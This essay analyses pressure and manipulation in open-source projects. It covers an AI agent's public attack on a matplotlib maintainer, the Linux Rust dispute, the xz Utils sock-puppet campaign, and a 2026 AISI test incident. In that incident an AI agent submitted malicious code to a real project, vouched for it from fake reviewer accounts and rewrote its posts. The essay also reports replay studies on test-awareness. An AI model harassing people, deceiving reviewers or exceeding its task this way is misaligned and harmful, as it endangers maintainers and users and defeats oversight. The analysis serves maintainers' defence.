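Matplotlib's maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine and wasn't worth having. A reader named John objected in the comments on Shambaugh's post that this undermined the first explanation for rejecting the patch. John wrote that a human beginner would also have wasted their time on the issue, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the drama by rejecting the patch for its performance rather than its author. Another reader, Iori, answered that a patch can fail for two reasons, and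 that a human would at least have learned something from the feedback.

Iori is right that the reasons are compatible, but John has a point that they work differently in practice. A contributor can check a technical reason and respond to it, while a reason based on identity leaves them nothing to improve and is more likely to feel like an insult. That is a reason to explain such rules well. The maintainers couldn't honestly have given a technical reason on 11 February, because they hadn't reached a technical conclusion yet.

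The agent could have found the policy before it began. Shambaugh pointed to the contributing guide and the comments on the issue. A newcomer might easily miss these, though, because "Good first issue" reads like an open invitation. By June 2026, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* explicitly listed agents that open issues, submit pull requests or post comments among the unacceptable uses of AI, and it included a warning that AI-generated pull requests on good first issues "will be closed". Matplotlib also asks contributors, in the same guide, to follow up if they have waited more than a few days for feedback, so the project does not object to persistence itself.

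Shambaugh also asked agents not to lobby the project about its AI policy. An agent can ask why a maintainer closed its pull request, but it can't argue that the policy is wrong. This seems acceptable because the agent's operator can still make that argument themselves. If nobody cares enough to do that, the maintainers lose little by not hearing it.

### The instruction file and the operator's account

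The agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously about six days after the attack. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward* includes their account and SOUL.md, the file of standing instructions that described the agent's character.

The file opens by telling the agent that it is important and a "scientific programming God". One instruction reads, "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" and tells the agent not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". Others tell it to have strong opinions and support free speech. But the file also tells the agent to prefer charm to cruelty, and the section headed "The Only Real Rule" forbids leaking private information and being an asshole.

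Nothing in the file orders an attack on anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how tame it is, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. But it could still go wrong, because "If you're right" could mean right about the code or right about whether the project should accept it. The agent may well have been right about the first and wrong about the second, and the file gives it no way to find out that it's wrong. An agent with these instructions could mistake a refusal based on policy for the bullying it was supposed to resist.

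The operator's other instructions probably mattered as much. The operator had told the agent to blog often and document its dealings on GitHub, so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. A post about the closed pull request was therefore routine. When the agent reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me", and nobody would read a draft before the agent published it.

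The operator says they didn't tell the agent to attack Shambaugh or see the post beforehand. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it, "you should act more professional". The operator left it running and, as Shambaugh points out, never explained why.

Shambaugh gave his own odds on what had happened.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence that Shambaugh gives |
|---|---|---|
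| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | Activity day and night, research and writing too fast for a person, an instruction file that fits the behaviour, and the operator's account |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved | 20% | The operator is anonymous, may have made up the file, could send messages throughout, and waited six days |
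| There was no agent, and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it | 5% | Nobody had seen such an attack before, and people often pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

These are one well-informed person's estimates, and he was also the target. The evidence that an agent was involved is better than the evidence that it acted alone. Speed, typical AI phrasing and a 59-hour stretch of activity all count against a human writer, but we would expect them too if an operator had typed "write a post about him" in the eighth hour. To judge whether the agent acted alone or was told to write the post, Shambaugh has to rely largely on what the operator and the agent said afterwards. He has some independent evidence, such as the absence of further attacks, which doesn't fit a troll very well. It would be reasonable to put the operator's share somewhat higher than 20%.

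Within the 75%, Shambaugh distinguishes an operator who wrote a combative file from an agent that made its own file combative. OpenClaw, the program that ran the agent, lets agents edit these files. Misspellings such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a human author, while other lines read more like a model's work. The operator couldn't say when "Don't stand down" had entered the file. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote some lines, the agent added others, and nobody paid much attention to the result.

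### Whether autonomy matters

A maintainer should classify the comment with the link the same way under all three explanations, because its words, its target and its likely effect on the next refusal don't change. Shambaugh had to answer it without knowing which explanation was true, and he told the agent so in his reply. If the classification depended on who had decided to attack, he would have had to wait six days for an anonymous account that he still couldn't verify.

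The agent's notes described a target, a counterattack and a plan for responding to further refusals. If a human had written them, nobody would hesitate to call this an attempt at pressure. A reader who thinks that a program acting alone can't attempt anything can still treat the notes as a prediction of what it will do next.

Autonomy does affect what the maintainer should expect. An operator who ordered an attack may stop after getting revenge or attention. Until its instructions change, an unsupervised agent might do the same thing in any project that turns it down, even without a grudge. Blocking it in one project then does little to protect the others, so somebody has to reach the operator.

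It matters more for blame. A reader who signed as "ag" disagreed with Shambaugh's view that the answer mattered less than people thought, arguing that vagueness about who did what lets people pass off deliberate malice as a machine's innocent error. That is a fair warning. An operator who orders an attack is as responsible for it as if they had written it. One who writes a combative file, gives the agent a blog and tells it not to ask questions is guilty of carelessness. If the agent rewrote the file itself, the operator had less reason to foresee this particular attack, but they still let it edit its own instructions and didn't check them.

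These differences shrink once the operator knows about the reaction. From then on, they could have switched the agent off or taken the post down, and each day they did neither was their choice, whoever had written the attack.

The agent disputed this in a later GitHub comment. It wrote that its operator had told it not to waste effort arguing with maintainers, but only after the incident, and that a boss who corrects an employee afterwards "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand". This is backwards, because a boss who gives a warning in advance has done more to prevent the harm. The agent also asked what an operator can do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions, but an operator can turn it off. Shambaugh found the comment confused, and it is poor evidence about who did what, because the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself.

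### What the apology changed

The agent published an apology titled "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". It wrote, "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer", and promised to read project guidelines more carefully and to focus on the work rather than on people. It also apologised in the pull request.

So an agent can retreat as abruptly as it escalates. In its apology, the agent also identified the right fault, moving from the patch to the person, rather than just regretting its tone. It is much harder to say what prompted the apology. By then people in the thread had criticised the agent, Shambaugh had explained what it should have done and held off on a ban, and the operator may already have sent their one-line instruction to be more professional. Any of these could have been enough. Shambaugh's restraint at least did no harm, and an immediate ban would have left the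 agent unable to apologise in the thread.

But the attack stayed online. Anyone who found it by searching for Shambaugh's name would read that he was prejudiced and insecure, and might never see the apology. An agent loses no pride by apologizing, so taking down the post or putting a correction at the top would have been better evidence of a change. It would also have undone some of the damage.

The agent's later conduct was mostly reassuring. It kept submitting changes to other projects, which was fine in itself if those projects accepted agents, and Shambaugh knew of no further attacks. But a week is a short time, and we don't know how many of those projects refused its work. Also, if the agent hadn't saved its promise in its files, its next session would start with "Don't stand down" but without the promise.

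A maintainer in Shambaugh's position can accept an apology like this and still treat the earlier comment as pressure. They can ask the agent, or preferably its operator, to correct the post and change the instructions that led to it, and let the agent back in only once both are done. Shambaugh went further and asked the operator to shut the agent down. Its GitHub account had become inactive by the time he published the operator's story. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve the public record of the incident.

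## Going public and appealing to outsiders

MJ Rathbun published its complaint about matplotlib on a website, where most readers had no say over the pull request. Contributors can have good reasons to go public. A bug may affect thousands of people who have never opened the project's page, and if the only maintainer never answers, there is nobody inside the project to persuade. Whether taking a dispute elsewhere is a sign of pressure depends largely on what the new audience can do.

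### What each audience can do

Some audiences can change a maintainer's decision. In a large project, these include other maintainers, a steering committee and, for complaints about behaviour, a conduct committee. Writing to them is an appeal, even if the first maintainer resents it.

Other outsiders can't decide anything, but they have a stake in the outcome or know something useful. The date library's users in Brazil can report how often the Portuguese bug affects them and test a fix. Their evidence can change m, the merit of merging in the earlier model. If the maintainer won't accept a fix, they can switch to another library.

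Everyone else is a bystander, someone who doesn't use the library and knows only what the contributor has told them. Bystanders can send the maintainer angry messages or think less of the maintainer, which raises k, the burden of refusing, without changing m. The maintainer's employer is usually a bystander too. Because the employer has power over the maintainer's job but not the date library, copying them into a dispute about Portuguese dates only frightens the maintainer.

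A public post reaches all three groups, so it helps to look at what the contributor asks readers to do. "If this crashes for you too, please add your version number to the issue" is a request to users, even if most readers are bystanders. "Look how this maintainer treats people" doesn't ask users for anything that would help anyone decide.

Going public is a less clear sign of escalating pressure in agents because some of them, like MJ Rathbun, blog routinely about their work. MJ Rathbun brought its outside audience to bear on the decision when it linked the post in matplotlib's thread. A link like that is stronger evidence of pressure than the existence of a blog.

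### The Linux kernel dispute of February 2025

Linux kernel developers write mostly in C, but since 2022 they have also experimented with Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. *Resistance to Rust abstractions for DMA mapping* (Corbet, 2025) describes how a dispute over Rust began. In January 2025 Abdiel Janulgue posted patches to let Rust drivers use direct memory access (DMA), which moves data between a device and memory without involving the processor. Almost all devices use DMA, so Rust drivers would be of little use without it.

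Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the DMA code, replied, "No rust code in kernel/dma, please". Danilo Krummrich, one of the Rust developers, pointed out that the patches didn't put any code in that directory and said that the Rust developers would maintain the new code themselves. After several days of silence, Krummrich wrote that they would assume Hellwig had no objection, which is the kind of inference LLVM's rules forbid. Hellwig did object, because he thought any second language would make Linux "impossible to maintain". Another developer supported him, citing a Rust build problem that had delayed other work, though Greg Kroah-Hartman blamed that on a tooling issue that people had missed over the holidays.

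Krummrich then asked Linus Torvalds or Kroah-Hartman to decide. This was a proper appeal to people with authority over the code. By 30 January neither had ruled.

Hector Martin joined the thread a few days later. Martin led Asahi Linux, a project that brings Linux to Apple's newer Macs and relies on a graphics driver written in Rust. He copied in Torvalds and wrote that if Torvalds stayed silent, the Rust developers should merge the reviewed code and ignore Hellwig's "overt attempt at sabotaging the project". He also posted about the dispute on social media, where he had thousands of followers.

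Two graphics developers who supported the Rust work objected to this. Simona Vetter complained of a pattern that went back years. Dave Airlie wrote that the Rust and graphics teams were already handling the matter and that ["being toxic on the right side of an argument is still toxic"].

On 6 February, Martin (2025) answered in *Re: On community influencing*, complaining that maintainers blocked good projects without technical justification, that important contributors had given up after repeated hostility, and that polite criticism had changed nothing. He finished, "If shaming on social media does not work, then tell me what does". Torvalds (2025) replied the same day that "maybe the problem is you". He accepted that the process had problems but thought it worked, and wrote that "social media brigading" made him want nothing to do with Martin's approach.

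Krummrich gave Martin a gentler answer, advising calm, consistent technical arguments and a search for other routes within the community. Martin replied that technical arguments can get code into the kernel but can't solve social problems. This is the best case for going public, because if the people who run a process are the problem, an appeal within it leaves them to judge themselves. Martin also had few means of influence besides publicity. He lived on donations, and he believed that nearly all senior kernel developers had corporate salaries.

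Vetter conceded that conduct in the kernel community still wasn't good enough and wrote, "So please do call out broken things". Vetter objected to imprecise attacks, which left the people working on reform to repair the damage, and had also heard privately that Martin's posts were discouraging contributors. But in the same email Vetter suggested, without giving evidence, that Martin might need the attention to attract donations, which Martin denied. The email also included an obscene dismissal. Three days later Vetter called its wording "a disaster" but stood by the sentiment.

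Martin also disputed the word "brigading", which usually means organising a crowd to descend on someone. In a later email, he wrote that he had been the victim of real brigading and that his critics were themselves attacking him on social media. His point about his critics is fair. But someone with thousands of followers can set off a wave of hostile messages without asking for one, so denying intent doesn't settle how his posts affected the people named in them.

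Martin resigned as a kernel maintainer on 6 February and as leader of Asahi Linux about a week later. Torvalds sided with the Rust developers. According to Ojeda (2025), who leads the kernel's Rust work, Torvalds had told him and Hellwig so in a private thread, apparently by 9 February. On 20 February Torvalds told Hellwig publicly that the patches hadn't touched the DMA code at all, and that maintainers control their own code but not who uses it. Krummrich replied that the original appeal had been made to get an answer on exactly this point. Leemhuis reports in *Rust DMA dispute in the Linux kernel* that Hellwig gave up two of his six maintainer posts, including the one for DMA. In December the kernel's maintainers judged the Rust experiment a success, according to Corbet's *The state of the kernel Rust experiment* (2025).

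Martin's side won, but Torvalds would eventually have had to decide whether to take the code even without the shaming. The row may have hurried him, since he had left Krummrich's appeal unanswered, but by his own account the publicity only put him off. Martin had also noted that his polite complaints concerned other incidents. In this case, Krummrich's appeal was only days old and still pending. Martin's grievance had substance, but he took it to people who couldn't decide it while Torvalds, who could, was still considering it.

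### How outsiders received the agent's post

The people who could have reversed the decision reacted badly to the agent's post. SoylentNews' *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* includes reactions from three matplotlib developers. Jody Klymak wrote, "AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world." Tim Hoffmann urged the agent to behave and try to understand the project's AI policy. Shambaugh called the post "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR [pull request] closed".

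The agent did better with outsiders. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen across the internet sided with it, generally where somebody had linked directly to its blog. People who had read his account or the full thread were less likely to agree with the agent. This is one person's impression, and people who share the agent's blog may already sympathise with it. But the pattern is plausible, because the post misled readers partly by leaving things out. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes a passage in which the agent wrote that the maintainer had closed its pull request "Not because it was wrong. Not because it broke anything." That was true at the time, but a reader who didn't know that the maintainers had reserved the issue for beginners could easily conclude that Shambaugh was prejudiced.

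Even sympathetic coverage introduced errors. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* presented Shambaugh's estimate about comments as an estimate about commenters. It also reported that the agent's code "wasn't up to standard", whereas the maintainers later objected to the speed-up itself.

The technology site Ars Technica made a much worse mistake on Friday 13 February, when it published an article about the attack with quotations from Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, said he had been ill and rushing, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of Shambaugh's words. Ars Technica pulled the article that day, according to 404 Media, and admitted the fabrication on Sunday in its *Editor's Note* (2026). It later fired Edwards, as TheWrap reports in *Ars Technica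 Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

Some readers took the retraction to mean that the attack itself was in doubt, so in *Forensics and More Fallout* Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it. He still thought the system had worked. The publication had a reputation to lose, over 1,300 people commented on its statement, and it corrected the record under its own name. Nobody could put the same pressure on an agent whose operator was anonymous.

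It is hard to know how typical this reception was. In November 2026, Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

### Why a correction costs more than an accusation

Shambaugh spent hours writing a reply on the day of the attack. He was unusually well prepared, since he understood how such agents worked and had already removed his personal information from data brokers. By his account, the reply succeeded "for now". If a maintainer with five free hours a week spent three of them on a reply, they would lose the time for six reviews, while the agent could write another attack in minutes.

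The difference comes partly from how much work each side has to do. An accuser can write "he rejected it out of prejudice" in one sentence. To answer, Shambaugh had to explain the AI policy, the purpose of issues for beginners and the work he had put into this one. Readers also have more reason to doubt him, because a guilty person would deny the charge too.

The reply then has to reach the people who saw the accusation. Suppose 10,000 people read the accusation and a quarter of them believe it. If the reply reaches 40% of those 2,500 and convinces half of them, 500 change their minds and 2,000 don't. Even if it convinced everyone it reached, the other 1,500 would still believe the accusation. Some people will also first hear of the accusation from the reply.

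Anyone who publishes criticism therefore has a strong reason to check their facts first and, ideally, to show the maintainer a draft. This doesn't make public criticism wrong, because a maintainer can also deny a true complaint in one sentence, and the contributor may then need days to assemble the evidence.

### When public criticism is warranted

In the earlier example, a malformed date crashes any server running the date library. A contributor might report this privately, write again after two weeks, and after three months of silence publish the details with a way to avoid the crash. The report has moved from a private email to the open internet, but this isn't objectionable pressure, because users can now protect themselves by blocking malformed dates. Including a deadline in the first email would make it even clearer that the purpose is to protect users.

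The contributor should be careful about explaining the silence. Writing "I wrote on these three dates and received no reply" gives users a fact that helps them decide whether to rely on the library. Adding that the maintainer doesn't care about their security would be a guess, since the maintainer may be in hospital.

A closed process is harder to judge. In a May 2026 update to *Resigning as Asahi Linux project lead*, Martin wrote that he had spent the past year raising the kernel community's conduct problems privately. He says that the leadership teams responsible stalled an investigation for months and then refused to act. If so, he tried the route his critics had recommended, and it failed. But he published few details because he thought it would change nothing, and outsiders can't check a private investigation. Some secrecy is justified, because the kernel's conduct committee has to protect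 the identity of people who report incidents. A project can still publish how many complaints it received, how long they took and whether anyone can appeal. A project that doesn't publish even that has little ground for objecting when a complainant goes public.

Such criticism, if accurate, also informs people who are deciding whether to contribute to the project. They can't change past decisions, but they have a stake in how the project treats contributors. This argument is stronger for the kernel, which a great many people depend on, than for the date library. A volunteer who declines to offer an appeal hasn't wronged anybody, and the public needs to know little more than "this project has one maintainer, who has decided against Portuguese dates."

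### What separates the cases

| Case | Internal channels | What the audience could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krummrich's appeal to Torvalds | Krummrich had tried to reach agreement with Hellwig | Decide | Torvalds later confirmed the main point |
| Martin's public criticism | Polite complaints about other incidents; an appeal in this one was pending | Mostly make refusal unpleasant | Torvalds upheld the grievance, but Martin also alleged sabotage |
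| MJ Rathbun's post | It hadn't asked for an explanation or appealed | Mostly make refusal unpleasant | True in part, with guessed motives and invented details |
| The ignored crash report | Private reports went unanswered for three months | Protect themselves | Anyone can reproduce the crash |

No number of failed appeals entitles a contributor to publish something false. Trying internal channels first matters less in an emergency. If attackers are already crashing servers, users need a warning today, even if the maintainer hasn't had time to reply. A maintainer reading a hostile post often can't tell at once whether its author has appealed elsewhere, but can see what the author asks readers to do. The author may ask for something useful, such as testing a patch, avoiding a dangerous function or reviewing a decision. If the author instead asks readers to criticize the maintainer personally,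 the maintainer can treat the post as pressure even if every fact in it is correct.

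## Invented supporters and false consensus

Hector Martin's followers and MJ Rathbun's readers were real people who could make up their own minds, but a contributor can also invent an audience. A sock puppet is a false identity that makes one party look like several independent ones. In 2022, somebody probably used sock puppets to gain control of xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems rely on. During a safety test in July 2026, an AI agent created sock puppets to get malicious code past a real maintainer.

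### Why independent voices count

Suppose the date library's maintainer thinks there is a 10% chance that the Portuguese bug affects many users. Four accounts then complain about it. Assume, purely for illustration, that the accounts belong to four different people, each of whom would have a 30% chance of complaining if the bug were widespread and a 10% chance if it were rare.

Each complaint is three times as likely if the bug is widespread than if it isn't, so each one triples the odds that it is. Those odds start at 1 to 9. After one complaint they are 3 to 9, a 25% chance, and after four they are 81 to 9, a 90% chance.

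This assumes that the four people decided separately. If the maintainer knows that one person writes from all four accounts, the chance stays at 25%, because the last three complaints were bound to follow the first and add no evidence.

Even a slight suspicion of sock puppets can make honest users' complaints much less persuasive. Suppose the maintainer sees a 1% chance that one person controls all four accounts. If the bug is rare, four separate people would all complain about 1 time in 10,000. One person with four accounts would produce the same complaints about 1 time in 1,000 (a 1% chance that the accounts share an owner, times a 10% chance that the owner complains). A single owner is now a likelier explanation than a coincidence, and the chance that the bug is widespread drops from 90% to about 53%.

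Real supporters can lack independence too. Ten users who read the same blog post and then gave an issue a thumbs-up may have only one observation of the bug between them. Two agents that run on the same model are likely to miss the same mistakes when they review a patch, even if their operators have never met.

In the earlier model, invented supporters can inflate both m, the merit of merging, and k, the burden of refusing. Inflating m is manipulation because it makes the change look more useful than it is. They also add pressure by raising k, since a refusal then seems to slight many people.

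### The xz emails, April to June 2022

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with others between 2005 and 2008 and was still maintaining the software, unpaid, in 2022. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending small, harmless patches in October 2021. By late April 2022, Collin had merged four of them, and a newer one, sent on 19 April, was still waiting.

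Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* reprints the emails that followed. On 27 April somebody using the name Jigar Kumar praised the work on the patch and predicted that users would wait years for the feature at the project's slow pace. (Cox dates Kumar's first email to 22 April.) The next day Kumar added, "Patches spend years on this mailing list." Both emails were gloomy but plausible, since the release Kumar mentioned was seven years old. They were also early, because the patch had been waiting for only eight days, and under GCC's rules even its author would have been expected to wait another week before following up.

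On 19 May "Dennis Ens" asked whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. The message was close to a model follow-up. Ens mentioned an unanswered question from a week before, noted that the code hadn't changed in over a year, named the features they wanted, and asked whether to add them to a private copy or wait. Collin apologized the same day and wrote that Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in future. He added that his resources were so limited that something had to change in the long term.

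On the public list, at least, Collin was the first to suggest a larger role for Tan, in reply to a polite question.

On 27 May, Kumar complained about the patch again: "Over 1 month and no closer to being merged." This was true but gave Collin nothing to act on. Many real users write similar complaints.

Kumar had been complaining about a patch, but on 7 June he turned to who ran the project. He wrote in Ens's thread that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer", told Ens to wait for one or fork the project, and said that Collin had lost interest or didn't care. Collin could hardly answer this guess about his motives without talking about himself. The next day he wrote that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited his ability to care. He mentioned Tan's possible role again and reminded the list that this was "an unpaid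 hobby project".

On 14 June Kumar wrote, "Right now you choke your repo", and asked why Collin should wait for the next major release before changing maintainer. Kumar also dismissed the recent progress as small changes to test code. Four days earlier, Collin had merged a test change by Tan, who stood to gain from a change of maintainer. Kumar was therefore belittling Tan's work, which would have made the two look less like allies.

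In a second email, on 21 June, Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's mental health but advised him to be aware of his limits, because "the community desires more". Ens suggested handing over either the main version of xz or the Java one. Collin had disclosed his illness to explain the delay, and Ens used it as an argument for replacing him, claiming to speak for a community that nobody had consulted.

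A day later, Kumar asked Tan in the patch thread, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" Collin answered on 29 June that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change of maintainership was under way.

By the end of December Tan could merge changes directly. In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in xz that would have let whoever controlled it run commands on many Linux machines. Andres Freund discovered the backdoor on 28 March 2024, before most systems had received the affected version.

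Cox thinks the emails from Kumar and Ens were probably part of a scheme to get Tan more control, and writes that it worked. The emails probably helped, but Collin was already short of time and looking for help, and Tan had spent months sending him useful patches. Collin might have promoted Tan without them, though later.

### What would have looked wrong at the time

No single email would have justified an accusation in 2022. The best clue was what the two senders wanted. Users usually ask for a fix, a release or an answer. Ens did too at first, but a month later had stopped mentioning features and was discussing who should be in charge of the project. Kumar never described using xz, and over two months offered no test, bug report or review of the patch they were impatient to see merged.

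The accounts themselves offer weaker clues. Cox, citing the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that many of the email addresses never turned up anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Collin had no reason to search for them, and an address that a private person created for one mailing list wouldn't turn up elsewhere either. Securelist found similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages of all three identities, but so would anyone comparing messages from many honest people writing in a second language.

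Whether Kumar and Ens were fake is still uncertain. Securelist leaves open the possibility that Tan was a genuine contributor whom a small team manipulated in early 2024, and that two real users happened to complain in 2022. This seems unlikely, partly because something very similar happened in March 2024, when "Hans Jansen" asked Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the newest version of xz. Within about a day, two unknown accounts with the same style of email address had written in support. When a Debian contributor questioned whether this was the right way to update the package, one of the two asked whether it could "just be fixed" without a policy debate.

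Those supporters wrote that they were seeing error messages that the new version would remove. The errors were real, and the first version of the backdoor had caused them. Confirming that a supporter's statement is true therefore doesn't establish that the supporter is genuine.

A maintainer can learn more by imagining that one person wrote all the messages and asking which points still hold. The xz emails would still show that the project was slow and that Collin had too much to do, both of which he had said himself, but not that a community was demanding a new maintainer. Collin could then have looked for help at his own pace and considered more than one candidate. This exercise wouldn't have exposed Tan, whose patches were real.

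### The foundations' alert of April 2024

On 15 April 2024, two weeks after the backdoor became public, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, issued a joint alert. OpenJS had received a series of suspicious, similar emails under different names, with overlapping GitHub-associated email addresses. The sender or senders urged OpenJS to update one of its popular projects because of "critical vulnerabilities" without identifying any, and wanted to become a maintainer despite having done little for the project.

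The alert also gave maintainers a list of warning signs. Several concern people:

- friendly but aggressive and persistent pursuit of a maintainer by someone the community barely knows
- a request from a newcomer for maintainer status
- endorsements from other unknown people, who may be sock puppets
- false urgency, especially if it would lead a maintainer to cut a review short or skip a safeguard.

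Others concern the code, such as files that a person can't read, deliberately obscure source code and unusual ways of building the software. The foundations also advised maintainers to notice when an exchange makes them feel inadequate or guilty about not doing enough. Ens's second email fits that description fairly well.

Most of these signs fit honest people too. Projects that need help want newcomers to offer it, and an enthusiastic newcomer may be both friendly and persistent. The endorsements are a stronger warning sign, particularly alongside a request for authority, because it is normal for an unknown person to volunteer but much less normal for two other unknown people to recommend them.

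Jacob Bachmeyer, replying to a summary of the alert on a security mailing list, doubted that the OpenJS emails came from attackers as capable as those behind xz. Tan had contributed for a long time before seeking control, while these senders wanted it immediately, which looked to Bachmeyer like ordinary criminals copying the technique without the patience it requires. Bachmeyer also proposed treating any claim of a vulnerability as suspicious if it lacks useful details. This rule works well for private messages, where an honest researcher has good reason to explain the flaw, but it is too strict for public ones, because careful researchers withhold details from the public until there is a fix.

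### False reviewers in the July 2026 incident

Patience matters less when an agent can create its own supporters in an afternoon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered this by accident while measuring how well models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the models access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

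In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent.

That agent had first tried permitted methods and failed. A mistake in its instructions had put the intended solution off limits, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. The agent then chose a real GitHub project, wrongly believing that the test network used the project's software, and submitted a pull request containing malicious code. It emailed the developer to urge them to approve it.

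A member of the public who was suspicious of the code examined it in an isolated environment and posted a warning. The agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair." XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix them while trying to put the malicious code back. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

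The agent then used false accounts to vouch for its code. One claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for its independent review, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities*. The agent also considered returning under yet another name. The maintainer still refused the code, and the attempt ended after 34.5 hours when the agent reached its usage limit. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

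The maintainer thus had a warning from one stranger and reassurance from several accounts, so a simple count favoured merging. The warning was better evidence because it was based on code that the maintainer could inspect, while "I found no malware" offered nothing to check. Only their number gave the reassurances any weight, and since a single party had written them all, they had no value as evidence.

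Kumar and Ens had posed as impatient users, and Mythos 5 added a false reviewer. A false reviewer is probably more dangerous than false users, who exaggerate how many people want a change but still leave the maintainer to read it. A false review seems to save the maintainer that work, and a maintainer with five free hours a week and forty pull requests waiting would welcome the help.

Some of the agent's other messages would look fine in an honest thread. Newcomers wrongly accused of planting malware will also call the warning unfair, and contributors often edit their posts to correct mistakes. An honest contributor correcting something important after a challenge can leave the original visible and add a note. Silently rewriting the post makes the person who gave the warning look confused or dishonest.

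In a related episode, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. The agent now posting from an account may therefore not be the one that earned its good record.

### The replay studies

AISI and Anthropic each published a study of the incident on 23 October 2026. Both replayed parts of it in simulation, so no real maintainer was at risk.

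*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that its target was real. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full record with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 clarifications, and let the model continue. One clarification, for example, was that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In separate trials, the researchers asked the model directly about the situation.

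With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. The plain prohibition was far more effective than facts that could have led the model to conclude it should stop.

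Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's replays, where Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when researchers first edited its notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic called this "momentum" and described the social engineering as a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its internal evaluations.

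This is discouraging for maintainers, because an agent is already well into its task by the time its pull request arrives. Telling it "I'm a real person and this could hurt people" is unlikely to achieve much. Closing the pull request and reporting the accounts to the platform is a better response.

Both studies found that newer models behaved better. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, while three other models starting from the same point did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI's researchers put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios where a similar attack was possible. An agent could progress through several stages, including creating a false identity and influencing a human reviewer. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider,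 and the main reason in its written reasoning when it stopped short.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
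| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate of attacks doesn't always mean restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver anything, mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. Opus 4.8 tried in only 8% of runs but created a false identity in 27%, and it might have gone further if it hadn't so often run out of room for its reasoning. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

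Anthropic and AISI disagree about why Anthropic's newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. AISI's researchers can't rule out that the newer models did better because they noticed they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered it much more often.

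The last column of the table gives some support to Anthropic's explanation, since the newer models mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside their task. But a model that suspected a test would presumably write the same. Both explanations could also be true, because training could have improved both the models' conduct and their ability to recognise tests. Evidence from ordinary use, where models have less reason to suspect a test, would help to distinguish the explanations. Maintainers also need this evidence, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking doesn't protect them.

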